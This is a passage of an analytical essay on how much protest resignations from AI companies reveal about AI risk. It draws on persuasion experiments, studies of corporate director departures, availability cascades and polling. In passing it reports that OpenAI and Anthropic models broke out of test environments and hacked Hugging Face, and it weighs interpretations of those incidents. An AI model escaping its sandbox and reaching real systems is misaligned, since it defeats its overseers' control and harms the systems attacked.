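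Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is an even clearer exception. He had been at Meta since 2013 when he told staff that he would leave at the end of 2025 to start a company, according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025). The Decoder linked his exit to tighter controls on publishing research, political differences with Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, and a restructuring that had reduced his team's influence. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, and that many people in AI safety "have an agenda to push".

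Brundage and LeCun both disliked limits on what they could publish, but Brundage expects to work on the dangers of AI for the rest of his career, while LeCun thinks many of them are overblown. An outsider who knew only that both had resigned would have learned nothing about the danger. LeCun is also subject to selection effects and has interests of his own. Reporters seek him out partly because a pioneer who isn't frightened makes a good contrast with Hinton and Bengio. He also runs an AI company, and he says talk of extinction is hurting the industry.

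### Evaporative cooling

Resignations also change the companies that people leave. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2007) explains this with an analogy from physics. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by trapping it behind a barrier that only the fastest atoms can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the ones left behind are colder on average. Yudkowsky thinks something similar happens when a scandal or a failed prediction shakes a group. The members with the most doubts leave first, so the remaining group is more fanatical on average even if nobody in it has changed her mind. The remaining members then hear fewer objections and may become more extreme themselves.

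His evidence consists of anecdotes, such as a mailing list where a few social democrats insulted the libertarians until most of them quit or stopped posting, and the list's politics moved to the left. But the first part of the argument is arithmetic. At an AI company, the doubters are the people who think that building the technology may be a terrible mistake. In the first invented company, a year of resignations lowers the average estimate among those who remain from 12 percent to 11.3. After five years with no hiring, it would be about 9.2 percent, and fewer than two of the five people whose estimate was 70 percent would be left.

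Resignations lower the average estimate slowly, and hiring can easily lower it faster. If the company doubled by recruiting 100 people whose average estimate was 8 percent, the average for everyone would immediately fall to 10 percent. An outsider worried about a company's culture should probably pay more attention to whom it hires than to who resigns.

The arithmetic leaves out the damage that one well-placed departure can do. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left. Obsolete's *End of an Era* took Brundage's exit as a sign that OpenAI as people had known it was dead. Most of the researchers on those teams kept their jobs or moved to other teams, so the average opinion at OpenAI may hardly have changed, but no group still had the job of pressing those worries. Leike seems to have feared this, because in his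 farewell, which Fortune (2024) quoted, he told the remaining staff, "I am counting on you," and asked them to change the company's culture from inside.

A resignation can also encourage colleagues to speak up. Within two days of Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had publicly said things about Anthropic that they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Colleagues who had assumed they were alone in their worries could see that they weren't.

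Bengio's letter would test the theory properly if many people acted on it. Suppose all 20 staff at the first invented company who put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent or more took his advice. The average among the remaining 80 would fall from 12 percent to 5. Alberto expects roughly this to happen at real companies, with enthusiasts speeding up once nobody is left to slow them down. (He goes on to predict, not very seriously, that the enthusiasts will then go home too, since the outcome no longer depends on them.)

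Bengio grants that there are good reasons to stay, including access to information and resources that the public doesn't have. Worried employees leaving would not trouble him much, however, because he doesn't believe they slow the companies much. He argues that safety work at the companies is failing to restrain a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. If he is right, a company loses little caution when its cautious people leave, and other projects gain their skills.

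Leike's experience supports Bengio, because his team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised it. But a team that loses most of its arguments may still win a few important ones, and outsiders would rarely hear about those. Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He wrote that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to it, and told his readers that it lacks time "and people like you". An alarmed researcher who can move to a well-funded non-profit gives up less than Coxon did, so the researcher's resignation would be a weaker signal.

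### Which parts of a warning to discount

Selection distorts a leaver's estimate of the danger more than it distorts anything else she might say. In the invented company, a listener who took the average leaver's estimate as the view inside would overestimate that view by 35 percentage points. The leaver can't correct for this precisely, because she doesn't know how worried the other staff are or how readily each kind of person resigns. An anonymous survey that reached nearly everyone at a company would be a far better guide to opinion there than any number of resignations.

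The discount should also apply to forecasts without numbers. Coxon told TIME that loss of control was "the default trajectory in the next couple of years" unless people acted. This was his personal forecast, and of the thousands of people who have worked on these models, the one the public would be most likely to hear it from is someone who believed it strongly enough to resign.

Numerical forecasts are also easy to misread. Axios observed that inside an AI company, a 10 percent chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside increasingly hear it as a safety alarm. Many forecasts also come with conditions that get lost when people repeat them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they built it "without more robust alignment". Someone who thinks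 the companies will solve alignment first could agree with him and not be especially worried.

Leavers' reports about their colleagues should be discounted less than their own estimates. Benton's claim that many of his colleagues are terrified doesn't depend on his own estimate, but alarmed people tend to have alarmed friends, and he limited his claim to people he knew. Coxon's conversations before he left have the same limitation, and colleagues who thought he was being silly may have been too polite to tell him.

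Whether an incident happened doesn't depend on who reports it, so listeners don't need to discount the facts because the most alarmed people may be the ones who resign. Coxon and LeCun both accept that OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Coxon thinks the incident made the escape of an AI system from human control seem plausible. LeCun thinks the models did exactly what someone had asked them to do, inside sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and that such incidents are "totally preventable". The security experts in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, argued that the recorded incidents call for tighter oversight rather than panic. Listeners can weigh these interpretations against the published details of the attack without working out who is the most alarmed.

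Readers should ask what a departing employee has left out. Someone who resigns in fear is more likely to describe the one test a model failed than the forty it passed, so the account may be misleading even if each fact in it is accurate. The remedy is to look for the other forty results, which the company has good reason to publish if they are reassuring.

An argument can also be judged separately from the person who makes it. Benton thinks that companies that agreed to slow down together would currently risk breaking competition law, so they need legal protection first. A competition lawyer who has never worried about AI could tell him whether he is right.

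## How audiences react to protest resignations, and what such resignations predict

The listener in the earlier examples updates her beliefs by multiplying odds, which almost nobody does. Psychologists have tested how real audiences respond to speakers who argue against their own interest, and economists have measured what happens to companies after directors leave their boards. Neither group was studying AI, but their work bears on whether a resignation convinces the public and whether it predicts trouble.

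### Speakers who argue against their own interest

In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published an experiment in which students read a newspaper interview with Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano, a habitual criminal. In one version Joe argued for more lenient courts, and in another he argued for stricter courts and harsher sentences. Other students read the same arguments from a respected public official. Joe was about as persuasive as the official when he argued for stricter courts, but when he argued for leniency, his readers' opinions moved slightly the other way.

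Joe's readers had no reason to admire him. They could have dismissed a plea for leniency as what any criminal would say, but they couldn't dismiss his call for harsher sentences that way. American judges use similar reasoning when they admit hearsay that was damaging to the speaker.

In a 1978 paper, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken looked more closely at what audiences suspect. Students at the University of Massachusetts read a speech in which a political candidate attacked a company for polluting a river. They found the speech more persuasive, and the candidate less biased, when they believed he had a business background or was addressing the company's supporters than when they believed he was an environmentalist talking to environmentalists.

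The candidate's background and his audience raise different suspicions. A lifelong environmentalist may honestly think the company is guilty because he has only heard one side, which the researchers called knowledge bias. A candidate speaking to environmentalists may tell them what they want to hear, whatever he thinks, which the researchers called reporting bias.

Jacob Coxon's critics suspected him of both biases. People who called his post a marketing stunt were accusing him of reporting bias, and his lost shares are a good answer to them. Nathan Lambert's complaint that people at the AI companies are out of touch is about knowledge bias, which losing money doesn't disprove. Coxon's old job may partly answer that complaint, because most people would expect someone who spent three years making AI models more capable to defend them, just as the students expected a businessman to defend a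 company. If the students are a guide, he should have been more convincing than a safety researcher who gave up the same amount.

Joe and the candidate gave up nothing except, perhaps, their friends' goodwill, so these experiments test the effect of a speaker's interests rather than of sacrifice. They also don't show how much the speaker matters compared with what he says. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, tested that by giving people a message with either two or six arguments, from someone likable or unlikable. People who expected to discuss the topic at a later session, and so had a reason to think about it, changed their minds more after six arguments than after two, whether or not they liked the speaker. Those who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable speaker, but not by the extra arguments.

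Applying this to resignations involves some guesswork, because likability is different from sacrifice. But it would help explain why people reacted to Coxon so differently. Most of those who scrolled past his post had no reason to study it and would have judged it by who he was and what he had done. Journalists who had to write about it looked for arguments and complained that he had given too few.

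### Doing what one recommends

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that people are especially ready to adopt beliefs that a speaker acts on. Language let people mislead others with little effort, he argued, so early humans who believed whatever they were told would have been easy to exploit. It was safer to look for actions that someone who didn't hold the belief would avoid. A man who says a strange mushroom is safe is more convincing once he has eaten one. Henrich calls such actions credibility-enhancing displays, and he used them to explain why so many religions involve fasting, celibacy and painful rites, which show onlookers that the believers are sincere.

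Eating the mushroom does the man no harm if he is right. Doing so convinces people because anyone who thought the mushroom was poisonous would have a strong reason not to eat it, which again meets Spence's condition for a signal.

Gordon Kraft-Todd and four colleagues tested the theory in a 2018 paper in *Nature*. They studied a campaign in which volunteer organisers tried to persuade households in 58 Connecticut towns, with a total of 1.4 million residents, to install solar panels. Organisers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8 percent more households than those who had not.

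The researchers did not choose which organisers installed panels, so perhaps the most enthusiastic ones both bought panels and worked harder. To rule this out, they randomly assigned 1,805 people across three online experiments to read about an organiser with panels or one without. The organiser with panels was again more convincing, apparently because readers inferred that he really believed in them.

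Of the persuasion studies, the one on solar panel organisers comes closest to a protest resignation, but an organiser with panels has done exactly what he asks his neighbours to do. Yoshua Bengio, a professor, could not set that kind of example when he asked safety researchers to leave the frontier AI companies, though a researcher who had already left could have. Nobody is asking members of the public to quit anything. Coxon wanted them to believe a forecast, and his exit showed them that he believed it, but they still had to decide whether he was right.

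A fairly cheap experiment could measure this for AI. Researchers could show several groups the same short warning, attributed to someone who quit before his shares vested, someone who quit afterwards, a current employee, or a professor. They would ask readers whether the author believes the warning and, separately, how likely the danger is. Henrich's theory predicts that the groups will differ greatly on the first question. They might hardly differ on the second, which is the one that matters if the aim is to change what people think about AI.

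### Directors who leave quietly

Independent directors sit on a company's board without working for the company, and they watch its managers on behalf of the shareholders. Like AI researchers, they see things that outsiders can't, but enough of them have left, from enough companies, for economists to check what happened next, which isn't yet possible with AI researchers.

The most complete study is Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz's *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (2015), published in *The Review of Financial Studies* in 2017. They compared the lists of directors that 2,282 American companies sent to shareholders each year from 1999 to 2010, and found 7,154 independent directors who had left.

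Most of these departures were unremarkable. Being 70 or older roughly tripled a director's chance of leaving in a given year. Missing meetings more than doubled it, and joining another company's board raised it by about a fifth. The economists built a statistical model from facts like these and from the company's recent results. They called a departure a surprise if the model had predicted more than a 75 percent chance that the director would stay another year, and about 30 percent of departures were surprises.

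They then looked for bad events in the following 12 months.

| Event within 12 months | How common in any year | Increase after a surprise departure |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 points |
| Share price falls extremely sharply in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 points |
| Any of these, or a takeover that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 to 3.3 points |

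Expected departures did not predict any of these events. In the year after a surprise departure, about 220 in every 1,000 companies had a bad event, compared with 188 in every 1,000 overall. That is a real difference, but nearly four-fifths of the companies that lost a director by surprise had no such trouble. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, meaning that a surprise departure is about 1.2 times as probable at a company heading for trouble as at one that isn't. It should raise a listener's estimate of the chance of trouble from 20 percent to about 23 percent.

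Investors underreacted to these departures. In a sample of 361 surprise departures whose announcements did not coincide with other news, share prices fell by 0.4 to 0.7 percent around the announcement. Over the next year, the companies' shares did worse than those of companies with no departures by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a month. If investors had understood the news at once, they would have sold straight away and the shares would not have continued to lag.

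When a company runs into trouble after independent directors leave, their departure may have caused it, or they may have left because they saw it coming. To separate these explanations, Fahlenbrach and colleagues examined 124 independent directors who died in office. These directors didn't choose to leave, so if bad events were as common after their deaths as after other departures, that would suggest that losing a director causes the trouble. The researchers found no reliable increase after deaths and concluded that directors mostly leave because they foresee trouble.

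The small number of deaths limits this test, which could easily have missed a real effect. Using only sudden deaths gave an estimated increase of 3.6 percentage points, about as large as the original effect but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. However, fraud lawsuits and corrected accounts were, if anything, slightly rarer after deaths, which supports the paper's interpretation.

A safety researcher considering Bengio's advice needs to know whether departures help cause a company's trouble or only predict it. If companies get into trouble partly because the people watching them have left, her own departure could do harm, which she should take into account. An outsider who only wants to know whether to worry doesn't need to settle this, since a surprise departure is bad news either way.

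Among the surprise departures in the set of 361 announcements, only two directors cited a disagreement with management. The rest gave no reason or a personal one, such as having too many commitments. *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth*, by Keren Bar-Hava and colleagues, found that independent directors were more likely to resign when their company was about to do badly, and that they seemed to hide their real reasons.

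Company filings also rarely disclose disagreements behind resignations. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, read 54,404 notices that the companies now in the S&P 500 filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission between 2016 and 2024. Of the 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives they found, the companies disclosed a disagreement in only four, about 0.1 percent, though the rules require them to report one. When Peter Thiel left Meta's board, the company's notice mentioned no disagreement, but later reports described his frustration with its plans for the metaverse.

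Eckstein and Granov give several reasons for the silence that would apply at an AI company. Directors who complain struggle to find another board seat because they get a reputation as troublemakers. They may hold equity in the company. Delaware court decisions have left them unsure whether resigning could breach their duty to shareholders. The companies write the notices and have an incentive to keep them short. A small number of public complaints is therefore poor evidence that few people have complaints, as it was at OpenAI while its exit agreements were in force.

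### Directors who leave in protest

Dewally and Peck (2010), in *Upheaval in the Boardroom*, studied the rare outside directors whose resignations were announced in the press. They searched newspapers from 1990 to 2003 and found 52 such announcements with enough financial data to analyse. In half of them, the directors said they were too busy or had personal reasons. Dewally and Peck classed the other 26 as conflicts. Twelve of these involved complaints about uncooperative managers, and a few came with investigations or poor results. In seven, the directors gave no reason, so "protest" is too strong a word for some of the group. For comparison, Dewally and Peck drew 52 companies at random from those that had lost an outside director without a press announcement.

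| | Conflict (26) | Too busy (26) | Left quietly (52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company made a loss in the year before | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| Top managers changed in the year after | 58% | 33% | 4% |
| Company left the stock market within six months | 7 companies | None | None |
| Average share return over six months, compared with the market | +28% | −4% | −5% |

Protest resignations look like a much worse sign here than surprise departures did in the larger study. Within six months, more than a quarter of the companies in the conflict group were no longer on the stock market. Two filed for bankruptcy, two more were acquired, and the regulator pursued another for overstating its revenue.

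But much of the trouble was already visible to investors. More than half the companies in the conflict group were losing money before the director resigned, and the group's shares had done 18 percent worse than the market on average over the previous six months. Eckstein and Granov noticed something similar in their few outspoken cases, where the conflict had often become public before the company disclosed it. It would be useful to know how much a protest adds for someone who already knows the company is struggling, but 26 cases are too few to estimate that.

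Dewally and Peck conclude from the 28 percent rise in the share price that public criticism pressures boards into improving the company. I am cautious about this conclusion.

The rise is only marginally significant, and it had mostly disappeared after a year. Shares that have fallen a long way often bounce back. Dewally and Peck also assumed that a company's shares matched the market after it left the stock market, so the average may leave out some of the bankrupt companies' final losses. The changes in top management are better evidence that protests have an effect, although a board about to sack its chief executive might also have been quarrelling beforehand.

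About 60 percent of the directors in the conflict group sat on the audit committee, which checks the accounts, compared with 43 percent of their colleagues who stayed. The directors in the conflict group were also more likely to work in finance. They often left together. The 26 conflict cases involved 43 resignations, while the 26 "too busy" cases involved 26. Dewally and Peck took this as a sign that the conflicts weren't just personal quarrels.

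### How far a boardroom resembles an AI company

Safety staff are the people at AI companies who most resemble an audit committee. Jan Leike ran a team whose job was to find out whether OpenAI could control its future models, and David Robinson oversaw the company's safety reports. If the boardroom evidence carries over at all, their resignations should predict trouble better than Coxon's, because Coxon worked on building the models.

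Directors and researchers leave for different reasons, though. A director who expects a scandal can protect herself by resigning before it breaks, because other boards may not hire someone who was there when it happened. A researcher who expects an embarrassing accident can protect himself in the same way, but if he expects human extinction, resigning won't save him or his reputation. So this motive for leaving early applies to ordinary corporate trouble, such as a lawsuit, a security breach or a broken promise, and has little to do with catastrophe.

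The outcomes also differ. Researchers can check within a year of a director's departure whether shareholders have sued. They can't measure how often resignations precede human extinction, because no company has ever caused it and nobody would survive to study it if one did.

Boards are also small. The companies in the large study had between six and seven independent directors on average, so one departure removed about 15 percent of the people overseeing management. A researcher who leaves a company of several thousand is a much smaller share of its staff, and companies that size lose people every week.

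Someone could still repeat the directors' study on AI companies, counting safety incidents and broken commitments as the bad events, but there would be too little data. Following five companies from May 2023 to the end of 2026 gives about 18 company-years, compared with the more than 14,000 that Fahlenbrach and colleagues had. Eighteen is far too few to detect an increase from 19 percent to 22 percent.

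Boardroom resignations help in judging how much a departure should count as evidence. An unexplained exit by a well-placed insider is weak evidence of trouble within a year. A public protest is probably much stronger evidence, especially when it comes from several people who were responsible for checking the thing they complain about. Neither provides much evidence about what superintelligence would do.

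### Why Coxon's warning travelled so far

Lichtenberg compared how many views the best-known farewell posts drew on X. Leike's post in May 2024 had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million in its first 48 hours, and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* later put it at more than 7 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million within days and had more than 150 million by the afternoon of 10 September, according to Fortune.

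Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reported for the Associated Press that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight. But X counts views, so one person who sees a post three times can count three times, and some viewers would have scrolled past without reading. The comparison with Leike and Sharma is still fair, since X counted their views in the same way.

The size of Coxon's sacrifice can't explain the gap in attention, because his post had spread before Axios reported what he gave up. Sharma left the industry too, but his post drew about a twentieth as many views. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth in 2024, but he isn't on Lichtenberg's list of earlier warnings.

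Coxon's message was different, which probably mattered. Leike complained about one company's priorities, and Sharma about a world in several crises. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone and that the people building it knew this. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks fear is the simplest story and the hardest to look away from.

But Geoffrey Hinton and others had been saying frightening things about AI since 2023, so the message can't be the whole explanation either. Lambert suggests that people had become more receptive to such warnings by September 2026. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced about a week apart that their models had escaped from testing environments and got into real computer systems. AI was also making headlines with mathematical breakthroughs. Lambert writes that Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg" without knowing what would happen.

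Coxon did have some help. Lambert reports that he had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the day Coxon posted, and within a day Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks had backed Coxon from inside Anthropic. Lambert also guesses that Coxon told AI safety groups about his plans that morning and asked them to spread the word. Lambert describes the effort as "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a political campaign, and says nobody involved knew how far it would go.

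Coxon arranged an exclusive, which shows that he wanted attention and expected to get some. That counts against him, since he could foresee some of his rewards, but only slightly, because a sincere person who thought everyone was in danger would also want as many people as possible to hear about it.

### Availability cascades

An audience can also grow because it is already large. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this process an availability cascade in their 1999 paper *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. When a few people talk about a danger, others can think of it more easily, so they consider it more likely and talk about it too, which spreads the belief further. People who doubt the danger may also keep quiet to avoid looking heartless or foolish.

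One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old chemical dump. In 1978 residents' fears for their health became national news. Families left their homes, and in 1980 Congress passed an expensive law to clean up toxic waste sites across the country. Kuran and Sunstein argued that the evidence of harm to the residents never justified the scale of the alarm.

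In this account, an availability cascade requires only repetition, and people don't need to reason at all. In the information cascade among the signatories of the July letter, by contrast, each newcomer had a sensible reason to copy the others.

In September 2026, for example, a woman might have seen Coxon's post, then a headline about it, then a senator quoting it on television, and at the weekend her brother-in-law might have asked whether she had heard that AI is going to kill everyone. She would feel as though four people had told her the same thing, when the other three had only passed on what Coxon said.

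Lichtenberg, who applied the idea to Coxon, pointed out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether the warning was right. By the same logic, the small audience for Sharma's letter doesn't show that he was wrong, and if public interest fades next year, that won't be evidence that the danger has faded.

Some of the agreement was independent of the cascade. Hubinger had worked on the problem for years and Marks had signed the letter in July, so both already held their views when the attention in September gave them a reason to speak up. It is impossible to tell whether the same is true of most of the others who joined in.

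### Politicians and polls

Politicians responded quickly. Within about 48 hours, according to Lichtenberg, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. No earlier warning had produced a similar response. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill, after a decade of hearings had failed to do so.

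Sanders was already calling for AI regulation, so Coxon gave him an occasion to repeat his view but didn't change it. Cruz, by contrast, had championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, so he was arguing against his usual position, as Joe "The Shoulder" did when he asked for stricter courts. But Cruz's remark committed him to nothing, and the midterm elections were eight weeks away. Lambert thinks many of the politicians were simply taking up an issue that was gaining attention.

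Lawmakers would show more commitment by passing a law than by giving a quote. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later in September. According to Reason's November article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Congress has not passed it.

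It is harder to tell whether Coxon changed the public's mind. Lichtenberg's polls are about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Opinion in those polls moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building data centres quickly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about higher electricity bills. Gallup found that at least 71 percent opposed having a data centre nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants.

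Coxon can't have caused a change that happened six months before his post. Lichtenberg suggests that the change helped him, because people who already disliked the industry were readier to believe the worst of it. That is plausible, but a person can object to a data centre because of her electricity bill without having a view on extinction. If dislike of data centres helped his post spread, some people who shared it may have been expressing annoyance rather than fear.

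A pollster trying to measure Coxon's effect on opinion would need to have asked the same question about AI risk shortly before 8 September and again shortly after. Even then, other news in between could have changed the answers. Political scientists have a neater method for unexpected events. If a survey is already under way, they compare people who answered the day before the event with people who answered the day after. Suppose 1,000 people had answered a question about extinction on 6 and 7 September and another 1,000 on 9 and 10 September. If 30 percent of the first group and 38 percent of the second were very worried, Coxon's post and the coverage of it would be the most likely cause. Asking again in December would show whether the worry lasted. If it was part of a cascade, some of it would probably have faded.

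### Whether repeated warnings wear out

On the day Coxon's post passed 150 million views, Emily Forlini began her Fortune article about it with "Another day, another doomsday AI post". She covers the subject every day, so she would tire of it before most people. The view counts show no sign of fatigue up to that point, since the latest warning was by far the most widely seen. But people can view a post without believing it, and the counts don't show whether people will care about the next resignation.

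Weather forecasters have studied a similar problem for much longer. In a 2009 paper, *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where more of the recent warnings had been false alarms. A typical difference in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths, presumably because people had learned to ignore the warnings.

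If audiences tire of warnings about AI, they will do so differently than with tornado warnings, because nobody can yet call the AI warnings false alarms. A tornado warning expires within the hour, but Coxon's forecast runs to the end of the decade. Until then, whether people keep listening to him depends on smaller things, such as whether the companies have accidents. Another attack like the one on Hugging Face would make the warnings seem more urgent, and two quiet years would make them seem less so, though neither would settle whether the forecast was right.

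Even audiences who aren't bored have good reason to trust the tenth viral resignation less than the first, because by then anyone can see that people who resign this way become famous. They would be wrong only if they also came to trust the first one less, since it happened before anyone could see that.

Lambert also worries that people may stop listening to milder warnings. He expects enthusiasts for faster AI to write off all safety concerns as the delusions of "doomers", and finds it increasingly hard to argue that AI is risky without also saying that it may kill everyone. If he is right, people who warn about hacking or biological weapons will be taken less seriously, even if they never mentioned extinction.

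The weather research also contains a possible remedy, which is to state a probability with the warning. In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, volunteers decided whether to treat a town's roads against ice, with advice from a forecasting system. Too many false alarms led to worse decisions. When the advice came with the probability of freezing, people followed it more and decided better. A forecast of a 30 percent chance of ice isn't a false alarm if the roads stay dry.

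Hubinger put a 10 percent probability on his warning, while Coxon gave no number. If humanity is still here in 2036, people who remember Hubinger's figure can reasonably think he may have been right. Coxon's warning may be remembered only as an AI researcher saying that everyone was going to die, which Coxon never said, and people who remember it that way will probably think it was wrong.
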